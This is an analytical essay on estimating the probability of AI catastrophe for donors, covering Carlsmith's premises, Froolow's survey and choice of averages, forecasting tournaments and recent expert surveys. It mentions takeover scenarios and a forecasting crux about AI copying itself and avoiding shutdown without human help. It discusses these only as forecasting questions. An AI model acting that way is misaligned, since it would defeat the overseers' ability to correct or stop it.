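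Another argument for putting AI risk first is that other work won't matter if misaligned AI kills everyone, but this argument requires that outcome to be nearly certain. At a 10% risk, other work keeps 90% of its value. Even if saving a child from malaria did the child no good unless humanity survived, the effective cost of saving a life would rise only from $5,000 to about $5,600. At a 90% risk, it would rise to $50,000, but people who are that pessimistic often doubt that funding alignment research will help much either.

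Nuclear war could also have made every other project irrelevant, but few people concluded that doctors should stop treating patients. Defenders of prioritizing AI risk reply that AI is far more dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear weapons. That difference is a good reason to spend much more on reducing the risk from AI than the risk from nuclear weapons, but it doesn't make malaria nets less useful.

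A more cautious reason is that AI will change so much that nobody can tell which projects will still make sense, so donors should save their money until its effects are clearer. Predictions of total change have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None of these happened, and diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter. Some knowledge, such as which conditions cause chickens to suffer, should also keep its value whatever AI does. A field that stops work for ten years loses the people who know how to do it. Uncertainty great enough to rule out a plan about farming may also rule out many plans about AI.

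Defenders can say that saved money grows. Greaves and MacAskill cite real returns of about 7% a year on risky investments between 1870 and 2015, which would double a donor's money in about ten years. A donor who waits can also use what people have learned by then. Defenders can add that the opportunity to work on AI safety will close, whereas many other problems will still be there afterwards. These are fair reasons to delay a project whose benefits would come decades from now, but poor reasons to delay malaria nets, because a child who would die this year can't benefit from a larger grant in 2036.

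The case for putting AI first doesn't require any of these claims. A campaign for hens can keep its full value and still do less good per dollar than an AI grant. The dispute therefore still depends on the break-even probability and on what particular grants achieve. 80,000 Hours focuses on AI but doesn't tell everyone to work on it. It says that a person might have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, and that each additional person working on a problem tends to add less than the last.

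### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The larger the future, the smaller the probability needed to justify spending on it, and some people think this shows a flaw in the reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if following it means always taking such a gamble once the prize is large enough, however small the chance of winning. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

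Rejecting fanaticism also has problems. An argument by Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas runs roughly as follows. Someone can save a thousand lives for certain or take a 99% chance of saving ten times as many. Most people would take the gamble. Each further step lowers the chance by 1% of its current level and multiplies the lives by ten, so after about 2,750 steps the chance is below one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, that last gamble is better than saving a thousand lives for certain. Anyone who disagrees must refuse some step, however many extra lives it offers in exchange for a very slightly lower chance.

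This objection concerns the chance that a donation prevents a catastrophe, which is much smaller than a 1% risk of the catastrophe itself. In the example at the start, $1 billion has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or one in 100,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's more conservative figures. They point out that nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile cycle journey, where the risk of dying is about one in a million. The objection therefore has little force for a government or a very large foundation.

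The charge of fanaticism has more force against an individual donor. If $10,000 has an effect proportional to that of a $1 billion grant, it has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people, or eight lives in expectation. Spent at $5,000 a life, the same money would save about two people, and it would be far more likely to save anyone at all. A donor can reasonably feel that choosing AI risk is fanatical, even though the catastrophe itself has a probability of 1%. But this feeling is hard to turn into a rule. It takes a hundred thousand such donors to give $1 billion, and if each decides that their own chance is too small to count, nobody funds the work. Under a rule of ignoring any chance below one in a million, a foundation could grant $1 billion, but someone with $1 million could not add to it.

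In the version that counts future generations, the expected number of future lives also depends on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% credence in humans settling the whole Milky Way would by itself add 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, far more than Earth could ever hold. Someone who doesn't want such a remote possibility to decide where money goes can use the smallest estimate instead, which assumes that nobody leaves Earth and that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If that assumption holds and $1 billion really does remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, AI work is still 4,000 times as cost-effective as malaria nets.

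## Averages, spread and the chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a donor thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. A break-even calculation needs a single probability, and the two obvious ways to get one are the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean, half the sum of the two figures, is 10.05%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.4%. The choice of mean therefore changes the probability by a factor of about seven, even though the donor's beliefs are the same.

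Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, used a geometric mean to argue that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), his entry in the Future Fund's contest, he surveyed 42 people and calculated from their answers that the risk was 1.6%, though nearly all of them had put it higher.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Froolow looked for models that listed the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each a probability. He found only Carlsmith's, plus ten reviews of it that gave different probabilities for the steps. He then surveyed readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk, and 14 of the 42 who replied described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone had already invented AGI and set no deadline. He also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately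 use AI to cause.

| Step, given those above | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
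| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The respondents' separate answers were fairly consistent with their overall views. When Froolow asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, the average answer was 23.2%, and 39.1% among the experts. The experts differed from the rest mainly on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

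Froolow then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each time, the computer picked an answer at random from the respondents' answers to each of the six questions, then multiplied the six answers. A simulated world might therefore combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of alignment. Froolow took this method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to study why people see no sign of aliens.

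In about half of the simulated worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%. (Froolow averaged the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and converted the result back to a probability. For small risks this is almost the same as averaging the probabilities.)

Low results are common because a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If the fifth answer is 10% instead, the product of the first five is 1.3%, and even a 100% answer to the sixth question can't raise it. Ten of the 42 respondents gave a probability below 10% to at least one step, so the simulation often drew such an answer.

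### Which average to act on

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.65%. Under the Future Fund's thresholds, 1.6% was low enough for the largest prize and 9.65% was too high for any prize.

For a donor, the arithmetic mean is the right average to use. Suppose the risk is either 0.1% or 20%, and $1 billion of AI work would remove a hundredth of it. The work would save 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive if the risk is 0.1%, and 16 million if it is 20%. The average is 8.04 million, the same as for a single risk of 10.05%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean would give 1.1 million and make the work look seven times less cost-effective than it is.

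A commenter on Froolow's essay made the same point with a bet. A player tosses a fair coin and then a second coin, which is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. The player gets $80 if both coins land heads and otherwise loses $20. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so over many games the player wins a quarter of the time and gains $5 a game on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of winning of about 9%. A player who relied on it would expect to lose about $11 a game and would therefore turn down a good bet.

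Each result in Froolow's simulation is a probability of catastrophe, so averaging the results gives the overall chance. An average can mislead in the work on aliens because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is whether there are any. Froolow quotes an illustration in which God tosses a coin to decide whether to create 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so seeing none shouldn't surprise anyone.

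Geometric means are more useful for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and they have been more accurate than simple averages in some large tests. But anyone who prefers them still has to decide whether to average before or after multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The averages in the table above are geometric means of odds, and they multiply to 18.7%.

The average also depends on whether the answers are shuffled between respondents. A commenter gave the example of one respondent who answers 10% to all six questions and another who answers 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If the answers are shuffled, most simulated worlds contain several of the 10% answers, and the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. Shuffling raises the linked-steps problem again because it treats the steps as unconnected. When another commenter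 asked, Froolow calculated the averages with each person's answers kept together.

| How to combine the survey answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Keep each person's answers together, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Shuffle the answers, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Keep each person's answers together, geometric mean | 2.3% |
| Shuffle the answers, geometric mean | 1.6% |

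The comparison is approximate because some respondents skipped questions, but the arithmetic means run from about 10% to 17%. Which end of that range is the better estimate depends on whether pessimists are pessimistic about every step because the steps really are linked, or only because of temperament. Both ends are far above 1.6%, and the Future Fund's own 15% falls between them.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Froolow left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. He had already changed every answer of 0% to 1%, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero. In the example of the two possible risks, lowering the smaller one from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts the geometric mean from 1.4% to 0.4% but leaves the arithmetic mean at about 10%. A donor's budget shouldn't depend that much on the exact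 size of a negligible risk.

### Why the spread still matters

Froolow replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that people were paying too much attention to averages of any kind. For example, the average number of human legs is slightly below two, but a shop that ordered trousers for that number of legs would not sell any.

He also gave the example of someone who buys a house in a neighbourhood where the average house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says that the houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and the others 1%. The buyer should first find out who wired the house. If it was Smith, the buyer should rewire it or sell, and if not, the buyer can skip the expensive insurance. Neither response is the one that would make sense at 10%.

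Froolow thinks a high risk from AI might justify giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI. If the risk is low, governments could treat it more like the risk of natural pandemics, relying mostly on good behaviour and responding on a huge scale if something goes wrong. He wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a long international slowdown in AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe, but would also delay medicines and economic growth, doing as much harm as a 2% chance of catastrophe. The slowdown would cut a 20% risk by ten percentage points, but a 0.1% risk by only 0.05. A government that thinks these two risks equally likely, and can't find out more, should go ahead, because the average reduction is about five points, which outweighs the harm. If it used the geometric mean of the two risks, 1.4%,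 it would expect a reduction of only 0.7 points and would wrongly refuse.

A government that could learn the true risk first would slow development only if the risk was 20%, for an average net gain of four points instead of three. The information is therefore worth about one percentage point of risk, or nearly 80 million lives in expectation. So the arithmetic mean is the right guide to a choice that can't be delayed, and the spread shows how valuable it would be to learn more first.

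The spread of answers in Froolow's survey shows how much people disagree, not how much research could reveal in time. One respondent might think survival depends on events as unpredictable as a coin toss in 2040, while another thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Both would answer 50%, but research might resolve the second respondent's uncertainty and couldn't resolve the first's. The survey doesn't distinguish between these views. Froolow suggests studying containment, because beliefs about it did most to separate his low-risk worlds from his high-risk ones.

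The spread can also change what a grant is worth today. Suppose $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk if the risk is 0.1%, but only 0.1% of it if the risk is 20%, because the problem is then much harder. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed suggests that the grant saves 4.4 million lives. Calculating the lives saved in each case and then averaging gives 840,000. A donor who is unsure about both the risk and the share removed needs to consider whether they are correlated.

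Emergency planners already prepare for a spread of outcomes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) chooses scenarios that are as varied as possible, rather than the most likely ones, on the grounds that the uncertainty is too deep to rank them.

### Adding time to the model

In his first essay, Froolow changed the numbers in Carlsmith's model but mostly kept its steps. In a second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's later contest, he reused his survey but changed the model's structure. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

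In Carlsmith's model, an AI catastrophe happens if every step in a sequence occurs, and no competing event can prevent it. Froolow added two competing events, so that an AI catastrophe had to happen before researchers fully solved alignment and before some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. The computer drew dates for these events from the survey answers thousands of times and counted how often each event came first. Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that only the new structure could change the result.

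Respondents typically expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, if one happened at all, and a solution to alignment in 2060. On those dates the solution comes a few years too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected it to come first. When the dates are drawn at random, the solution comes first in some runs, which a model that includes only one of the two events can't show.

The fall of about three percentage points is only partly good news, because some of that probability moved to the other disasters. It also depends on Froolow's assumptions that alignment research succeeds all at once, removes the whole risk, and mainly needs time. On those assumptions, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk. If researchers can solve alignment only by studying very powerful systems, a delay would help much less. Froolow acknowledges that money or expertise, rather than time,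 might be the limit.

Other changes to the structure would raise the risk. Froolow's models include only one AGI, but containing one system doesn't guarantee containing the next. If a second system independently posed the same risk, the total would rise from 6.7% to about 13%. Froolow argues that people debate the numbers in these models a great deal and their structure very little. He doesn't claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

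Some researchers had already worked on the structure of AI risk models. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to trace the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. It covered both how people build the AI and what the AI is like, and marked where someone could intervene.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the most ambitious attempt. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, the researcher who had put the risk at 3% on Carlsmith's premises. MTAIR maps the main disagreements about AI and how they depend on one another. For example, whether an advanced system pursues its own goals affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities might grow and therefore whether people would have time to correct mistakes. The map includes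 both takeover by a single system and gradual loss of control. It also covers the effects of different kinds of safety research.

Users can enter probabilities into the software and see what they imply, but the project set out to organise the debate and did not produce an agreed estimate of the risk. In 2022 Froolow expected the project to settle his worries about structure, but by his second essay he believed it had stopped after FTX collapsed. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a later project that aims to automate this kind of work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, found that people still dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the numbers in them. Most work on these risks is qualitative and deals with uncertainty by describing several scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

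### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a much better model could be wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what that possibility does to an estimate. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X given A), the risk if the argument is sound. The reader also needs the chance that the argument is unsound and the risk in that case. The overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the two risks, weighted by how likely each case is.

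Ord and his colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

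The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They separate errors in the background theory, the model and the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time was incomplete, and nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of a nuclear test expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

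They applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the danger spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Suppose there was a one in 10,000 chance that his argument was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was. The risk would then be one in ten billion, which is 10<sup>30</sup> times the stated figure. A safety report for an earlier collider had contained a serious flaw, and the machine ran for five years before anyone noticed it.

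Ord and colleagues say that correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes a moderate estimate, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. They were thinking of arguments that are very likely to be sound. The chance of a serious flaw in an argument about AI could easily be 20% or 30%, and the correction then matters a great deal.

Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at 1%. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall figure is 0.8% + 2%, or 2.8%. Now suppose a pessimist's argument puts the risk at 20%. If there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall figure is 14% + 0.3%, or 14.3%. The correction raises the low estimate and lowers the high one, but only because these examples assume a higher risk if the sceptic's argument is flawed and a lower risk if the pessimist's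 is.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Estimate of 1%, 20% chance of a flaw | Estimate of 20%, 30% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 29.0% |

Doubt about a model therefore pulls the estimate towards the fallback, so the fact that the model might be wrong is not by itself a reason to worry more or less. Modest doubt can also raise a low estimate by a much larger factor than it can lower a high one. With a 20% chance of a flaw, a high fallback can multiply the 1% estimate by more than ten. Even with a 30% chance of a flaw, a fallback of zero would lower the 20% estimate only to 14%. To bring it down to 1%, a sceptic would have to be at least 95% sure that the pessimist's argument is flawed.

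A modest doubt about a model can raise a low risk estimate above the break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 0.25% and someone's model puts the risk at 0.01%, AI work ranks below the alternative. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk estimate would be 3%. The combined estimate is then 0.31%, nearly all of it from the 3% figure, and AI work ranks above the alternative.

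People may therefore be tempted to choose a fallback without defending it. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises people who respond to an objection by giving their claim a small but significant probability, such as 1%, without offering much new evidence. When the stakes are enormous, even 1% is enough to win the argument. According to the post, a claim that initially seemed implausible needs extensive argument before anyone gives it such a probability. The same standard should apply to a sceptic who assumes that the risk would be negligible if the pessimist's argument failed.

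One way to defend a fallback is with a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. The physicists who studied the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole it made would evaporate. They added that one that didn't evaporate would be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge, which was unlikely. And if both arguments failed, natural collisions in space would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers cases in which the earlier ones are wrong. Carlsmith's three-premise version does much less to support his six-premise version, because he wrote both and the same mistake could affect them equally.

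As with the routes that Carlsmith's premises miss, the extra risk doesn't make every grant more valuable. In the sceptic's example, 2 of the 2.8 percentage points come from cases in which the argument is wrong. Suppose $1 billion of alignment research would remove 1% of the risk the argument describes, but none of the risk from dangers it missed. The grant would save 640,000 lives in expectation, whereas removing 1% of the whole 2.8% risk would save 2.2 million. The estimate before the sceptic allowed for a flaw was 800,000.

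## What forecasts and recent events say about each step

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows their median answer for each premise.

| Premise (by 2070, given those above) | Carlsmith in 2021 | Superforecasters |
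|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the conditions for an AI disaster were more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the answers on feasibility, incentives and alignment gives 42% for them and 21% for him. But if those conditions hold, their remaining answers imply a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, while his imply 25%. So their estimate is low mostly because they expect people to prevent the worst of the damage or keep control after it, not because they doubt that powerful AI will arrive or be hard to align.

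### 0.2%, 1% or 6%

The superforecasters also estimated the probability that all six premises are true. Their median estimate was 1%, five times the product in the table. The two figures can differ because multiplying the median for each premise doesn't necessarily give the median of people's overall estimates. Suppose three people estimate two premises. Ann answers 90% and 10%, Ben answers 10% and 90%, and Cara answers 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But Ann's and Ben's estimates each multiply to 9%, and Cara's to 4%, so the median overall estimate is 9%.

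On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if someone develops AGI by 2070. They thought AGI by 2070 was 40% likely, so this scenario adds about 2.4 percentage points to the overall risk. The question also covers another 130 years and includes routes to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's premises, which could easily explain the rest of the difference from 1%.

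The choice of figure can change the ranking of causes. In the earlier example with a break-even probability of 0.25%, AI work does slightly less good than the alternative at 0.2% and four times as much at 1%. The 1% figure better summarizes what the superforecasters believed, because it keeps each person's answers together. But unlike an arithmetic mean, it gives no extra weight to the most worried forecasters.

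Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he wasn't sure how far a record on short-range questions carries over to forecasts for 2070. He also thought that whether disempowerment is a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, on which forecasters have no special skill. Using his 95% for that premise raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%. But he accepted that he would have grown more confident if they had agreed with him, so he had to give their disagreement some weight.

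### A tournament and an organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people who accurately predicted what the other participants would say.

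| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

These figures exclude a future in which billions of people survive under permanent AI control, which Carlsmith would count as an existential catastrophe. Selection may explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

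Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns against reading too much into this. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

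The participants also divided imaginary budgets between risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. When the superforecasters allocated $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear war ahead of AI in their final answers. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the time. But the budgets covered only catastrophic risks, so they don't show how the participants would have compared AI safety with malaria nets.

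One participant later recalled that people barely argued in their part of the tournament. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the 11 concerned participants, all of them experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants.

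Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations would change their views. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two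 groups' estimates, or roughly one percentage point. The concerned group's other cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power, so evidence that changes one group's estimates may not change the other's.

The two groups disagreed much less about the long run. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Nearly all the danger the sceptics foresee would come too late to matter to a donor who counts only people alive today. A donor who counts future generations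 might accept the sceptics' view and still want to fund work on AI risk, though with less reason to hurry.

### The newer panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) included computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and think-tank researchers, so the panel depends less on AI safety circles than the 2023 study did. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of over 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

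| Experts' median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% applies only if AI progress is rapid. In that case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. A funder could reasonably rank work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war differently depending on how fast it expects AI to progress.

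Estimates that sound similar often concern much smaller disasters. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. In that paper, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The dollar figure is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

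The research group AI Impacts, whose definition is closer to Carlsmith's, asks AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 5% in the group's 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. A donor who trusted all the respondents equally would use the mean.

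Several things limit how far the AI Impacts survey can be trusted. Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The wording of a question can also change the answers by decades. Respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Since their answers about almost the same event differed by 56 years, they probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

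Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of later putting the original question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' agreement with the human median on that question adds almost no evidence, because they learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk.

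The newest surveys are small or didn't have researchers estimate a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Almost two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half the researchers in a survey, possibly the same one, wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

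### How well these forecasters predicted AI

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* uses four of them to show that the participants had badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
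| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Newer forecasts have had the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured in hours of skilled human work. The record when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters have raised their expectations in response to this kind of news. In mid-2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be about as important as the leading technology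 of a decade. Nine months later, they most often compared it to the leading technology of a century.

This record casts more doubt on their dates for powerful AI than on their forecasts of catastrophe. Good Judgment's superforecasters already thought powerful planning systems were 80% likely. Raising that to 100%, with nothing else changed, raises their 1% estimate only to 1.25%. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, so the probabilities of the later premises should change too. The forecasters' conditional answers give some idea of how much. Among superforecasters who answered the tournament's final survey, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. Assuming rapid progress raised the newer panel's estimate for 2100 from 2% to 10%. Correcting for speed might therefore multiply a sceptical estimate by four or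 five. That wouldn't raise 0.12% to 20%, although people who didn't foresee fast progress may also have misjudged its effects.

Accuracy also doesn't show which group to believe. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and neither beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of existential risk. The experts did better on AI, but they also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate there. They may simply have expected rapid change in their own fields.

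### Capability and incentives

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 most strongly supports the premises that powerful planning systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them. In the institute's 2026 timelines survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 75% chance of this happening by 2065. Together these imply a roughly 60% chance that by 2065 AI will outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The systems Carlsmith describes only have to outperform the best humans at some important tasks, so his 65% estimate for feasibility now looks low.

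AI has also begun to help with AI research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic's researchers reported that the model made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think they exaggerated. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies describing their own systems, and they benefit from looking advanced.

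Predictions of what comes next vary widely. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about an acceleration of AI research. The two groups gave a chance of between 8% and 20% that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

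Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that people might make do with narrow tools. That doubt now looks weaker, because AI companies are selling general agents and using them in their own research. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Much of that revenue comes from ordinary chatbots, so the growth is only indirect evidence of demand for planning systems. Raising feasibility to 90% and incentives to 95% would lift Carlsmith's original estimate from 5.1% to 8.4%.

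### Misaligned behaviour outside a test

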